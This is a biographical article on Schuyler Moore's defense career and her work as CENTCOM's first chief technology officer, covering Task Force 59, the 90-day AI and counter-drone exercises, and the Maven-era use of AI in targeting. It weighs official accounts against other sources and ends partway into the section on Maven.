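# Schuyler Moore: career and work as first chief technology officer of US Central Command

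## Education and defense posts before Central Command, 2010 to 2022

Schuyler "Sky" Moore is an American defense official who became the first chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM) in October 2022, at age 30. CENTCOM is headquartered in Tampa, Florida, and directs American military operations in the Middle East, Central Asia and part of South Asia.

CENTCOM is a combatant command, which directs forces from all the military services in one region or for one function. The services, such as the Army and the Navy, recruit and train people and buy most of their equipment. Each service supplies its share of a command's forces through a component. The Navy's component for CENTCOM is in Bahrain, where Moore worked just before her appointment. This division of responsibilities affects how new technology reaches the forces in the region, because they work under the command while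 the services control most of the buying.

Moore's degrees are in government and security studies, not engineering, and she came to technology through defense budgets and policy work. The most precise record of those years is the month-by-month résumé that the National Defense Industrial Association (NDIA) published for a symposium where she spoke. CENTCOM's accounts are less precise and in places more flattering.

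### Harvard and Kabul

Moore studied political science and government at Harvard from 2010 to 2015, taking a year off partway through to work. She told Building the Base, a podcast on the defense industry, that she spent that year getting to know the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Department of Defense, and ended it at a school in Kabul.

This was the School of Leadership, Afghanistan, a boarding school. Moore's NDIA résumé lists her as assistant to the director of student life there in July and August 2013. She wrote profiles and college résumés for the older students, taught self-defense and exercise classes to the girls, and sent out a daily account of life at the school and in the country. Afterwards she tutored an Afghan student in reading and writing once a week from the United States until June 2018.

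*CENTCAST Episode 11* (2023), CENTCOM's podcast profile of her, makes her stay in Afghanistan much longer than other sources do, saying she left Harvard for a year to teach there. According to both her résumé and her own interview, the whole break lasted a year, and she was in Kabul only for the last part of it.

She went because she was interested in women's education, but her interest shifted to security. She told Building the Base that half the time girls could not walk to school, and that some families withdrew their daughters because the Taliban had threatened them. She concluded that security had to come first because no social or economic project would get far without it. She also told Tampa's FOX 13 News, in *U.S. Central Command hires first-ever chief technology officer*, that she went because reading about a place was not enough and she needed to be "on the ground".

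Back in the United States, she interned at the National Defense University in the summer of 2014. There she published three articles on the Middle East and on Central and South Asia, wrote press statements for the Iraqi general Najim Jabouri, and compared the Soviet and American withdrawals from Afghanistan. In her last semester she was a teaching fellow for the political scientist Graham Allison's online course on American national security, running modules and grading assignments.

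### Consulting and graduate school

From July 2015 to June 2018, Moore worked at Renaissance Strategic Advisors, a Washington-area consulting firm for aerospace and defense companies, where she rose to senior analyst. Clients used such firms to learn which markets would grow and which companies were worth buying. She managed a model of the Pentagon's budget, which was her main tool. It tracked more than 2,000 procurement and research programs, forecast each one, and added up the forecasts to estimate the total defense budget. She also worked on undersea warfare and directed-energy weapons (lasers and similar systems).

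Moore then used graduate school to get into government. In *Office Hours*, a January 2021 question-and-answer session on the website Elpha, she explained that many government jobs call for a master's degree, and that a program near the agencies offered contacts and the chance to try different kinds of work through internships. She studied at Georgetown University from 2018 to 2020 and earned a master's in security studies, concentrating in technology and security. For part of that time she was a research analyst at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to the center's biography, *Schuyler Moore*. She moved to the Defense Innovation Board while still a student, before the center wrote the biography.

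### The Defense Innovation Board

The Defense Innovation Board is a panel of outsiders who advise the secretary of defense on technology and practice. Its members study a question, write a paper and vote on it, but the Pentagon is free to ignore the result. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) list ten voting members present on July 10, 2019, including the chairman, Eric Schmidt, who had earlier run Google, and the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson. The minutes list Moore among eight staff members without a vote.

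Members of such a board have other jobs, so much of the work between meetings falls to the staff. According to the minutes, that work in 2019 included interviews with service members, information-gathering sessions at universities, and a closed meeting with Pentagon leaders and commercial network companies. No public document sets out exactly which pages or findings came from Moore. Her advice in Office Hours on getting a recommendation accepted suggests that it took a good deal of diplomacy. She advised finding out who has a stake in the subject and dealing with opponents' concerns before any major briefing.

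In the NDIA résumé, she lists herself as project lead from February 2019 to April 2020. The projects were the board's report on 5G, its paper and recommendations on "zero trust" security, and its recommendations on the Pentagon's communications networks and for the Joint Pathology Center. The board wanted to digitize the center's large store of tissue samples.

In the first report, *The 5G Ecosystem*, Medin and Louie (2019) argued that the United States was building its fifth-generation mobile networks on the wrong radio frequencies. A 5G network gets its speed from wide strips of spectrum, which countries were looking for either below 6 gigahertz, mostly around 3 and 4, or in the millimeter-wave range, from about 24 to 300 gigahertz. Millimeter waves can carry a great deal of data, but they do not travel far, and walls, leaves and human bodies block them, so a network needs many closely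 spaced base stations. Medin and Louie cited an analysis of Verizon's trial in Sacramento, where some 150 base stations could offer service to only about 6 percent of homes in the tested areas.

American carriers were pursuing millimeter waves anyway, largely because the federal government, particularly the Pentagon, occupied much of the lower frequencies. China and most other countries were building networks at those lower frequencies, so manufacturers would design chips and handsets for that larger market. Medin and Louie expected American forces abroad to eventually communicate over networks full of Chinese parts, whatever the United States did at home.

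Three of the report's four recommendations are public:

- The Pentagon should plan to share some of its spectrum below 6 gigahertz with commercial users, starting with bands that Chinese networks already used. Suitable chips existed for those bands, which would save about two years of development. Medin and Louie did not ask the military to vacate the range.
- It should prepare for a "post-Western" wireless world, on the assumption that every network is open to attack. That meant backup connections, stricter checks on users inside the network, and a constant flow of data so that an enemy could not spot a surge before an operation.
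- It should press for trade penalties on insecure products. Medin and Louie suggested a tariff of perhaps 75 percent on goods from any nation found to have back doors or serious security flaws.

The fourth is in a classified annex. The argument depends heavily on the report's stated assumption that millimeter-wave networks could never cover the United States on a large scale. Medin and Louie acknowledged the military's worry that sharing would crowd its frequencies and degrade its systems, but judged that the benefits would be greater.

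The board voted to advance the recommendations. A month later, Ellen Lord, the Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition, told reporters that the department's 5G strategy would draw on the board's work and on studies by two other advisory boards (Pomerleau, 2019, *Pentagon studies how to secure 5G and beyond*). Her statement suggests that officials took the report seriously, but it doesn't show that they adopted any particular part of it.

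CENTCOM's announcement of Moore's appointment, *U.S. Central Command Hires Chief Technology Officer* (2022), called the study "her report on 5G technology" and said that the White House and Congress had received it. The command used the same words in the 2023 podcast profile. But the title page lists Milo Medin, a board member, and Gilman Louie as coauthors, and Inside Cybersecurity's *On 5G, Pentagon advisers recommend U.S. military share spectrum* also credited Medin. Moore says she was project lead, which is compatible with both accounts. She joined the staff in February 2019 and the report is dated April 3, so she worked on it as a staff member for about two months at most.

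The zero trust paper followed in July and took up a point from the second 5G recommendation. In *The Road to Zero Trust (Security)*, board members DelBene, Medin and Murray (2019) compared an old computer network to a house. Few people have keys, so the owner locks the front door and leaves the rooms open. A modern network is more like an apartment building, with many entrances and strangers in the corridors, where every tenant also locks their own door. Pentagon networks had come to resemble the apartment building, but their security still depended on the front door. According to the paper, this kind of security let Edward Snowden take such a wide range of files from the National Security Agency, since his administrator's account gave him access to nearly everything.

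Under zero trust, each application grants access only after verifying the user, then the device, and then that the user's role requires access to that particular resource. DelBene and colleagues advised the department not to wait for a complete rebuild of its old, separate networks. One office or widely used application could start with a few simple checks, using the identity card that military personnel already carry, and require everyone who wanted to connect to meet its standard. Their paper ends with eight questions for managers, including whether the organization encrypts all its data, continuously scans devices for malicious software, and removes people's old access rights when they change jobs.

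The board approved the paper by ten votes to none the day after its date, and all three authors voted. More than three years later, in November 2022, the Pentagon released a zero trust strategy, which Lopez (2022), in *DOD Releases Path to Cyber Security Through Zero Trust Architecture*, described as a plan for the next five years. Crediting the board with that strategy would go too far, because Google had been publishing on the approach since 2014 and the federal standards institute was already preparing its own report when the board voted.

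The accounts also differ on Moore's title on the staff. CENTCOM described her as the board's director of science and technology from 2019 to 2021. Her résumé lists her as director for only ten months, from April 2020 to January 2021, and the Georgetown biography lists her as a fellow before that. The résumé is more detailed and less flattering to her, which is a good reason to prefer it. CENTCOM also called her the youngest director in the board's history. That may well be right, but the history was short. The board met four times a year, and its July 2019 meeting was only its twelfth in public.

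Her résumé lists the board years under the Department of Defense, but in Office Hours she mentioned "my own contracting firm Artlin" while recommending contractors as a way into government. A contractor may have employed her for some of that time.

### The House of Representatives and the Navy Reserve

Moore was senior defense and foreign policy adviser in the House of Representatives from January 2021 to March 2022. It is unclear whether she worked for a committee or for a single member. The Middle East Institute in Washington introduced her at an event as having advised "for the Armed Services Committee" (MEI, 2023). Writing in January 2021, Moore described her position as adviser "to a Member of Congress".

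These are different jobs. Committee staff work for the committee's leadership and help assemble the annual defense bill, whereas an adviser in a member's own office prepares that member's questions, amendments and votes. Her statement is the better evidence because she made it at the time. She probably worked for a member who sat on the committee, and later biographies probably shortened this. She did not name the member, and neither CENTCOM nor MEI did later.

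According to her MEI biography, Moore wrote technology legislation "enabling AI adoption and capability-driven funding". "Capability-driven funding" presumably means funding a task, such as watching a stretch of sea, rather than a specific piece of equipment. The biography gives no bill or section number, and the provisions she helped write remain unidentified.

In February 2021, a month into the House job, she joined the Navy Reserve as an intelligence officer. She served part-time alongside her civilian career, though the Navy later mobilized her.

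### Task Force 59

Moore left Congress in March 2022 for Bahrain, to become chief strategy officer of Task Force 59. The unit began as a two-page white paper, according to The War Zone's *Navy’s Task Force 59 To Keep Tabs On Iran*. The Navy set it up in September 2021 as its first task force for bringing unmanned vessels and artificial intelligence into the fleet. By spring 2022 it had operating hubs in Bahrain and in Aqaba, Jordan. In NAVCENT's *Fifth Fleet Commander Explains the Role of Unmanned, A.I. in Middle East*, Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the Navy's forces in the region, said the unmanned vessels had sailed for more than 10,000 hours in total.

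The problem was coverage. At a Pentagon press briefing in December 2022, Moore told reporters that one destroyer patrolling the Red Sea was like one police car patrolling all of California (CENTCOM transcript, *U.S. Central Command Chief Technology Officer Schuyler Moore*, 2022). The task force's solution worked in stages.

Cheap sensors come first, by the hundreds or more: camera-carrying drone boats, drone aircraft and floating buoys. Many were commercial products not designed for the military. Moore told Building the Base that some of the best equipment came from a tuna-fishing company that had never thought of a defense use for its long-endurance drones and data-collecting buoys.

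The sensors produce far more pictures than people can look at, so computer vision software sorts them, labeling each vessel as a fishing boat, a commercial ship or a warship. Another program looks for behavior that does not fit the label. Moore's example at the briefing was a fishing boat in waters where people seldom fish, with no fishing gear visible on deck. Neither fact proves anything, but together they justify a closer look, and a commander can send the destroyer to a circle of perhaps ten nautical miles instead of searching the whole sea.

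Moore admitted that Iran was a difficult case for this method because much of the traffic that interests the Navy moves in many types of vessel that are not warships and do not fly the Iranian flag. She gave no figures for how often the software was right, so readers cannot tell how many innocent fishing boats it flagged for each smuggler.

Her own part in the unit is known mainly from her MEI biography, which credits her with finding and securing more than $20 million for the task force and with developing "the 59 model" for quickly choosing, testing and deploying robotics and AI tools. The biography does not identify where the money came from or how much of the work was hers rather than her colleagues'. *Schuyler Moore*, on the trade site ExecutiveGov, garbles the passage by saying she raised the $20 million "to develop 59 models of robotics and AI tools", when the 59 comes from the unit's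 name.

The briefing suggests that in this model, a new system went to sea early under close supervision and, if it worked, moved on to real operations in harder waters with less supervision. The early trials were needed because a company's promise that its boat could steer itself meant little until someone had watched it avoid other vessels. They also exposed simple failures while they were still harmless. Moore recalled that one piece of equipment was about to leave the pier when the director of operations asked its engineers whether it was waterproof, and they had no answer.

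The approach was tested most publicly in the summer of 2022, when an Iranian warship towed one of the task force's sail drones, which are unmanned boats with rigid sails. The drones had started as a trial and gone into operations after proving they could stay at sea for more than 200 days. Moore raised the incident herself when a reporter asked what happens if an experiment against a real adversary fails. She said the Navy lost a couple of hundred dollars' worth of cameras and that the drone carried no sensitive sensors or data.

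She considered it an acceptable loss, and a useful one because it made the task force think about when such boats would carry something worth stealing. She said the data could be erased remotely, or the containers could be built to flood and wipe the sensor. Both safeguards would protect the information, but neither would make the boat harder to tow. Her case for taking the risk therefore depends on the boats staying cheap enough to lose, and it weakens as the Navy puts better sensors on them.

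## Appointment and mandate of the chief technology officer

CENTCOM hired Moore on October 4, 2022, seven months after she moved to Bahrain. It announced that she would lead innovation at its headquarters, in its components and in the units below them. CENTCOM's podcast page dates her start to November, so she may have started some weeks after the announcement.

General Michael "Erik" Kurilla had taken command of CENTCOM that spring and summed up his approach as "People, Partners, and Innovation". In the announcement, he said this approach depended on bringing in talent from the military and civilian industry and empowering it, and that Moore would help the command lead in experimentation. He called her "a phenomenal talent with a rare set of skills". He used almost the same words for the chief data officer CENTCOM (2023) announced the next year, so the praise is weak evidence of why he picked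 Moore in particular.

Kurilla was interested in technology because he was losing forces. In CENTCOM's March 2023 posture statement to Congress, he wrote that its forces had shrunk by 15 percent during 2022 alone and by 85 percent since their peak in 2008. The command has almost no permanently assigned units. It depends on what the services send, and they were sending less as the Pentagon turned its attention to China. Al-Monitor's *US top Middle East commander tests new model of deterring Iran* (2022) described Kurilla as counting on unmanned surveillance and artificial intelligence to make up for the smaller presence.

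The plan also included the "partners" in the motto. Moore told Building the Base that the United States could not always ask a country to buy a $3 billion destroyer, but it could ask for one unmanned boat. Officers from other countries worked in the command's technology units and learned the new systems alongside the Americans. Kurilla wanted a fleet of more than 100 unmanned vessels by the end of 2023, with at least 75 from partner countries.

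### The case for testing in the region

The services already had laboratories, test ranges and buying offices, while CENTCOM had no technology budget. Moore argued that the headquarters still needed its own technology officer because a combatant command has real users, a harsh environment and live threats. She made the case at length in Defense One's *Right Hands, Right Place* (2023).

Her main example was the Mark XIV torpedo of the Second World War. In the summer of 1943, the submarine USS Tinosa fired 15 torpedoes at a Japanese tanker in one day, and by her account all but one failed to explode on target. The Navy had tested the weapon from barges in calm, shallow water, at unrealistically close targets, and few submariners had taken part. More than 70 percent of the fleet's Mark XIVs malfunctioned in the first two years of the war.

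Moore wrote that early research should stay in the laboratories, but that mature equipment should go to its users for testing as soon as possible. A fast boat that runs well off Rhode Island might last only half as long in the hot, salty water of the Gulf. Software has the same problem, because computer vision needs recent pictures from the place where people will use it. At her Pentagon briefing in December 2022, she gave another example. CENTCOM's radar screens showed so many contacts that one person struggled to find the dangerous ones, and the command could test sorting software on real traffic every day.

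The torpedo story supports only part of this argument. It shows that the Navy tested badly, a problem it could have fixed without a regional headquarters. The live threats are a stronger reason, since no range in the United States could offer regular attacks by Iranian-made drones. The climate matters too, but what works in the Gulf may still fail elsewhere. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, made this point when he appeared with Moore at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He recalled that the problem in the Pacific was condensation, which formed when people switched their computers off (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, transcript, 2024).

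### What the job consisted of

By the time of that panel, in September 2024, Moore had been in the post for almost two years. She said she had shaped the role in her own way, and that the title meant something different in government. A company's chief technology officer typically looks after one technology in depth, while she could list dozens. She divided her work into advising, facilitation and "pathfinding".

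Advising meant giving Kurilla the information to decide which technologies to adopt, which to start testing and where investment might be needed. Facilitation meant helping teams that were already doing good work, or, as Moore put it, putting "jetpacks" on them. One early case was Sergeant Mickey Reeve of the Massachusetts Army National Guard, who had used an aging laptop in his bunk in Saudi Arabia to write a program for training soldiers to counter drones. He knew the problem but needed developers, so the command put him in touch with the Army Software Factory.

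Pathfinding meant being the first in the command to work with a new technology, process or outside team. Her office would find and resolve the early problems so that the rest of the command did not have to.

Whichever of these she was doing, the goal was for every project to end with someone else owning the tool and using it in operations. "I am not the user," she said, and neither was her team.

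This is a more modest job than the one in the hiring announcement, which said she would lead innovation throughout the command. The official description later became more modest too. *U.S. Central Command Announces New Chief Technology Officer* (2025), CENTCOM's announcement of her successor, says only that the officer "advises" the commander on putting innovations to use.

Moore also had to share responsibility for science and technology with the J-8, the headquarters directorate for resources. They divided the work by how long it would take, with her office taking what it could deliver within about 12 months, or 24 in exceptional cases. She reasoned that the command's problems often arose faster than the normal cycle of engineering, buying and maintenance could solve them.

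The limit pushed her toward software, which is often quicker to deliver, but hardware could also qualify. Task Force 59's unmanned boats did because companies were already selling them. The limit ruled out anything that needed years of development, however serious the problem it was meant to address.

### Existing authorities and the three task forces

At the 2022 briefing, a reporter asked what new authorities, meaning legal permission to spend, contract or test in new ways, CENTCOM had received. Moore replied that the command was mainly trying to make better use of the authorities it had rather than pushing for new ones. Task Force 59 had already explored what the existing rules allowed, including how a command might lease equipment.

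She told Building the Base that much of the work was finding out whether a rule actually forbade something or whether nobody had tried it. Her office took such questions to policy officials and the command's lawyers, and often learned of options nobody there had known about.

Miller found the rules more of an obstacle in the Army. For example, he said that even if he could hold a cup and drink from it, an official might class it as immature because nobody had used it in combat, and insist that he pay for it with research money. He blamed how the rules are written and wanted the Pentagon's lawyers involved so that they understood what the technologists were doing.

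Bertuca (2025), in *CENTCOM submits $732M unfunded list; seeks prototyping authority*, reported that CENTCOM had asked Congress for permission to do limited prototyping. Kurilla also wanted $150 million in fiscal year 2026 to buy new systems for testing, according to Defense Daily's *CENTCOM Chief Wants $150 Million To Acquire Technology To Test And Evaluate*. These requests, both made after Moore had left, suggest that the old rules had let the command test what others built and paid for, but gave it little room to buy or build prototypes itself.

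Much of the testing took place in three task forces, one in each main component. Task Force 59, Moore's old unit, was the most advanced. The Air Force modeled Task Force 99 on it and made it official on October 13, 2022, nine days after Moore's appointment. In *AFCENT’s innovation Task Force 99 establishes ops, HQ*, Trudell described a unit of eight full-time airmen at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, with backgrounds ranging from cyber operations to metalwork. They began in a borrowed workspace and sponsored some of their development through a federal program for small businesses.

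Task Force 99's job was to improve the view of the airspace, speed up targeting and create difficulties for adversaries, mainly with small drones carrying various equipment. By February 2023 it had begun evaluating its drones in operations, according to DefenseScoop's *US Central Command’s new Task Force 99 begins drone operations* (2023).

The Army set up Task Force 39 in November 2022, mainly to stop small hostile drones. It helped develop Reeve's trainer and took part in Red Sands, a counter-drone testing program. It was also working on self-driving transport vehicles, mobile command posts and sensors for guarding borders. These details come from U.S. Army Central (2023), which had ChatGPT write the article to show its commitment to new technology and said so at the top. The article lists plans and projects but gives no test results.

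Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Moore's post was created "to oversee these efforts", but in practice the task forces belonged to the components. Task Force 99 had its own commander, and the Air Force general in the region promised it resources. Moore could connect the units with one another, with companies and with the Pentagon, and she could press for trials in cycles of about 90 days, but she does not seem to have controlled the units' people or money. Inside Defense's *CENTCOM launching joint task force to accelerate delivery of novel tech* reported that CENTCOM later launched a joint task force to align the components' work, so coordination evidently still needed attention after she left.

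### Colleagues and counterparts

The command later hired two technical specialists for its headquarters. One was Andrew Moore, who joined in April 2023 as its first adviser on AI, robotics, cloud computing and data analytics. He had directed AI at Google Cloud and been dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. In CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023), Schuyler Moore said that Andrew Moore would give the command "critical guidance" on organizing and using its data. He was also to work with the task forces.

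Michael Foster followed in November 2023 as chief data officer, responsible for data across the headquarters and components. He had a physics degree and had run machine learning at Maxar, a satellite imagery company. CENTCOM placed all three in its Innovation and Capabilities Integration Cell. The arrangement suited Schuyler Moore's background in policy, because she could concentrate on users, trials and bringing technology into service while the other two supplied more of the computer science. The command did not, however, publish an exact division of duties.

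The two service officers on the CSIS panel had titles similar to Moore's but worked closer to the funding. Justin Fanelli, chief technology officer of the Department of the Navy, reported to its chief information officer. He was also technical director of an office that carries out the Navy's digital programs, so he worked on both strategy and execution. Miller advocated for soldiers within the Army's system for deciding what it needs and buying it. His portfolio was broader than Moore's and included drones, electronic warfare and manufacturing, and he had colleagues who looked 10 or 15 years ahead.

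Moore said CENTCOM could give the services realistic "market research" by showing whether a product worked as promised and what wording a contract needed to ensure the product worked with other systems. The services, she said, could help the command put an immediate need into terms that made sense for a purchase lasting many years.

### The valley of death

Moore needed the military services most when a trial succeeded. Defense officials call the gap between a working prototype and a funded program the "valley of death". A unit tries a tool and likes it, but when the trial ends, no budget includes money to buy and maintain it. Moore told Building the Base that few companies have the capital to wait out the Pentagon's processes and pay people to argue their case in the meantime.

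She had heard people in Congress and at the Pentagon discuss the problem endlessly, mostly asking which mechanism might bridge the gap. At CENTCOM she came to think that the missing piece was demand from the tool's users. If it helped them, they would argue hard for it to their service and to the officials who set requirements and make purchases. Users also tended to ask for a result, such as a certain number of hours of aerial surveillance, and cared little which product delivered it, so there was room for unusual suppliers.

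This may not be enough because of how the Army budgets. Miller said that the Army divides its money into line items, plans them five years out, and "then we pretend that we're really good at guessing". Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, made much the same complaint to the Senate Appropriations Committee while asking for extra money. Under this system, a unit in Iraq can convince the Army that a tool is worth having and still find no line to pay for it. Moore's 12-month horizon made the mismatch worse, since a tool could be ready years before the next plan had room for it. New tools also join a long list of existing requirements. Miller said that the Army had generated 1,905 since 1979 and seldom canceled one.

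User demand probably helps a tool get into the next plan, or into a program that already has money for something similar, but someone still has to fund it until then. Fanelli's Navy pilot projects dealt with this by assigning each trial a person from the office that might later buy the product, who was responsible for moving it into regular acquisition. He also credited the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, with helping to fund projects that the Navy itself had not selected, including a mobile network in Guam.

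Moore had no buying office to involve in a trial. The $150 million that Kurilla later wanted would have covered only buying and testing equipment, so the services would still have had to pay to keep whatever worked.

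## Exercises and AI tools during her tenure, 2022 to 2024

Moore could influence how the command tested tools, though she could not buy them for the services. Her office's best-documented work is a set of exercises and contests, most of which repeatedly tested tools with the people who would use them.

### The 90-day cycle

Military exercises often end without much follow-up. At her Pentagon briefing in December 2022, Moore said CENTCOM would treat its exercises as "sprints", the software industry's word for short rounds of work with a fixed deadline. At each exercise, users try a tool on their normal work and tell its engineers where it fails. The engineers revise it over the next 90 days, and the users test it again at the next exercise.

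Scarlet Dragon Oasis, an early exercise, took place at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in early 2023. According to an opinion article in Breaking Defense (2023), the closing discussion was more about data requirements, cloud networks and data-sharing agreements than about aircraft or troops.

Moore told CSIS that in the first rounds, users and engineers looked at each other as if they spoke different languages, and her team spent much of its time translating between them. Later, users understood that they were there to find faults. She was glad to hear one call a program the worst they had ever used, because it was better to find out then than after five years of spending.

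Moore considered a tool successful if its users said it saved them time, made them safer, or made them more effective at their mission. This test is a good way to weed out software nobody wants, but a tool could pass by saving time while making mistakes its users did not notice.

### Innovation Oasis

Innovation Oasis was a contest for ideas from service members and civilian staff. CENTCOM held the first one in Tampa on October 14, 2022, ten days after it hired Moore, so most of the planning probably happened before then.

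CENTCOM's *U.S. Army Sergeant Develops Counter Unmanned Aerial System Trainer* (2022) reported more than 160 submissions and five finalists. Each finalist had 10 minutes to present and then took questions for 20 minutes from a panel of ten, which included the chief executive of the space company Blue Origin, executives from Google and Microsoft, and Kurilla. The panel scored originality, the potential to expand the idea, and the presentation. The published criteria did not cover who would fund or maintain the winning idea.

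Sergeant Reeve won with his counter-drone trainer, which let a team practice against simulated attacks on its own base. Users could set the drone's size, speed and payload. Moore said earlier trainers had been tied to one type of drone, which made them less useful when the threat changed. Reeve received a medal, a four-day pass and a place at a military school of his choice, but no money. Moore said Reeve would decide what happened to his intellectual property.

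CENTCOM's spokesman promised that the command would look to "urgently implement" the trainer across its units. In December, Moore set a goal of a finished product within 90 days, and DefenseScoop's *Centcom to test new counter drone training software at Red Sands* (2022) reported that the counter-drone program would test it the following year. Fielding was still ahead at the end of that month, when Hurd's *Massachusetts Army Guardsman wins CENTCOM innovation contest* (2022) reported that the Army Software Factory "will work on" bringing the trainer to the field.

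No public source confirms that units ever received the trainer. By July 2023 Reeve was the operations sergeant of Task Force 39, where he launched drones for a test of a different tool, a phone app that lets soldiers report drones they see. *USARCENT tests phone app that detects unmanned aerial systems*, by Army Captain Richard Moore (2023), describes that test at length without mentioning the trainer. Some bases may have used the trainer without an announcement, but CENTCOM had publicized the contest, the prize and the plans so heavily that it would probably have issued another press release if use had become widespread.

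The command held a second contest in May 2023. Marine Sergeant Steven Matsunaga won it with a dashboard for tracking deployments (Bowman, 2023, *U.S. Marine Corps Sergeant Develops Total Force Deployment Dashboard*).

### Digital Falcon Oasis

Digital Falcon Oasis was the main series of 90-day exercises. The Pentagon wanted to connect all the services' sensors, commanders and weapons, a goal so broad that Moore compared it to boiling the ocean. She told CSIS that CENTCOM started instead with one workflow, targeting, because it had clear limits and the command knew who did the work.

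Targeting begins when someone notices a possible threat, such as a launcher firing into the Red Sea. Analysts then gather evidence that it is a valid target, and other organizations, often in different places, review the proposed target and approve or reject it. CENTCOM had mainly done this by emailing PDFs and making phone calls. The new software put the information in one place where everyone involved could see it.

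The command was carrying out strikes throughout this period, so it could run the software alongside the old process on real cases. It switched only when the users said they were ready. This was a strong design because the new tool was tested on the same cases and under the same deadlines as the old method, and a failure did not stop the work. Running both could also have produced a direct comparison of speed and errors, but CENTCOM has not published one.

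Faster targeting raised the question of whether the right munitions were in place, which brought in the logistics staff. Planners then needed to know how their own tools would fit in. By September 2024 almost every directorate and component was taking part, according to Moore, and some ran extra exercises because one every 90 days was too slow for them.

The services had to connect their systems too. Miller, the Army technology chief on the CSIS panel, said the first round tested whether the Army intelligence brigade supporting CENTCOM could exchange information with Kurilla's command software. The second extended the link to the 18th Airborne Corps and the 82nd Airborne Division, which deploy in emergencies. Much of this work was dull. Moore described one side repeatedly sending data and asking whether it had arrived, until the other side confirmed that it had.

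SOFX, a military news site, reported that one exercise explored whether digital tools could help the command deal with more than a thousand threats in 24 hours. Moore (2023) argued in a Defense One article that October, written with Brigadier General Cogbill, that such tools had to run on live data or users would abandon them in a crisis. Someone at the closing briefing asked what the next exercise would show, and a user replied that they already relied on the tools every day and that the next updates would start on Monday. This reply is better evidence of adoption than a successful demonstration, but the account comes from the people running the program.

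Moore gave two examples of time saved by work of this kind. In early 2023 she said on Building the Base that a computer vision tool had cut an analyst's video review from eight hours to 45 minutes. At CSIS she quoted a targeting specialist who said that passing data between networks used to take 50 people four hours and now took one click.

Both are anecdotes without a published method. She did not name either tool or say how many times anyone had measured the result. The first figure does not show how much the software missed in those 45 minutes, and the second does not show whether 50 people worked for the whole four hours or mostly waited for one another.

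Moore deliberately preferred such stories to general performance standards, which she said tended to be "generally interesting to everyone and specifically useful to no one". That makes sense for engineers fixing a particular tool, but a service deciding whether to fund it for ten years needs more information.

### Desert Guardian

Desert Guardian addressed the problem of too many separate screens in a base's defense center. Each counter-drone sensor or weapon tended to come with its own screen, so soldiers with a few minutes to respond had to run between displays or shout to one another. Users had told Moore's team that even an excellent new sensor would make their lives worse if it added another screen.

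CENTCOM judged sensors mainly on whether they could pass data to another company's display, and secondarily on whether they could detect drones. Sensor makers had to explain their message formats, and the display maker had to provide well-documented interfaces that other companies could connect to. Moore hoped to give the services contract terms and questions for vendors that would work in any region and with any sensors.

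Miller explained that companies might resist because radar data arrives as coded strings that outsiders cannot read without documentation, and some makers treat the code as their property. He said the Army would turn such companies away.

The command asked for proposals in June 2024, according to C4ISRNET's *US Central Command to demo integrated counter drone sensors this fall* (2024). The companies spent a week in September connecting their equipment. Soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division then tested it against drones at Fort Drum, New York, from September 30 to October 4. The shared display was Lattice, made by the defense company Anduril. Anduril said that more than ten sensor teams had connected to Lattice, some of them in real time (Unmanned Airspace's *Sensor integration efforts demonstrated at CENTCOM C-UAS exercise*).

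The exercise succeeded by its main measure. Defense One's *How to build a multi-sensor anti-drone dashboard in just two weeks* (2024) quoted Master Sergeant Clark Davis of Moore's office, who said that adding anything to an established military system usually took 18 to 24 months. Comparing that with the exercise's two weeks somewhat overstates the improvement, because the two weeks exclude the summer's preparations. CENTCOM officers also had to negotiate with officials and reassure companies about their intellectual property, and the temporary setup at Fort Drum did not have to meet every demand of permanent service.

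The location fits poorly with Moore's argument that equipment should be tested in the region's heat and sand. But she had the right users, because the division was providing counter-drone support in the Middle East. In *10th Mountain Division hosts Desert Guardian* (Bowers, 2024), one infantryman called the interface "way simpler" than earlier systems. Moore said that looking at one screen instead of 12 gave soldiers a completely different amount of room to make decisions.

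CENTCOM did not send the system to the Middle East immediately. Moore said the next stage would use the data from Fort Drum to determine more quickly whether contacts were hostile. That may be harder than putting sensor data on a single screen, which makes the sensors easier to compare but does not by itself identify a drone. In January 2024 a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan, and The Wall Street Journal reported that air-defense troops had mistaken it for a friendly one.

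### Desert Sentry

Computer vision models are vulnerable in a different way, because an enemy can change how objects look. Moore and Foster, CENTCOM's chief data officer, gave the example of Russian crews who laid car tires across the wings of bombers, presumably to keep software from recognizing the aircraft. An enemy can make such a change in an afternoon, so engineers who update a model only twice a year cannot keep up.

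Desert Sentry tested whether users could make the changes themselves. An analyst would collect new pictures, label the objects of interest and retrain the model with little or no coding. The target was a working model in seven days or less, according to DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*. Foster called it a "gap filler" for urgent needs. For objects the military looks for all the time, CENTCOM would still rely on Maven, the Pentagon's program for applying AI to imagery and other data. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency ran Maven's computer vision work.

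About 100 vendors applied through the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, and CENTCOM chose five. In October 2024 each was to give its software to five groups of users and then have no contact with them until the trial ended. Usually, engineers sat beside the users. Moore said the trial would test whether someone at a forward base, with no engineer to call, could work out how to use the product. The users would grade it mainly on that, and the vendors would get detailed feedback afterward.

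It was the cleanest test in Moore's program because it isolated one claim and could show it was wrong. "Maybe we're wrong," she said of the idea that users could shape models themselves. But a person can find a program easy to use and still train a bad model with it, for example by labeling too few pictures or pictures that all come from one place.

CENTCOM has published no grades or accuracy figures from the trial. The only public outcome is a contract for the software company Raft. Raft announced one January that it had won the contract after a five-day contest "last fall". The announcement gives no year, so the contest may have been the trial Moore described or a later round. Raft said users had quickly built new models without data scientists, but it gave no scores and was advertising its own product.

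### Maven and the strikes of February 2024

At the December 2022 briefing, a reporter asked Moore whether AI was part of the process that leads to a strike. She said AI informed decisions by filtering the contacts on a screen, and that a human would always decide whether to use force. She said CENTCOM was using AI most heavily to learn normal patterns of activity in the region from past data.

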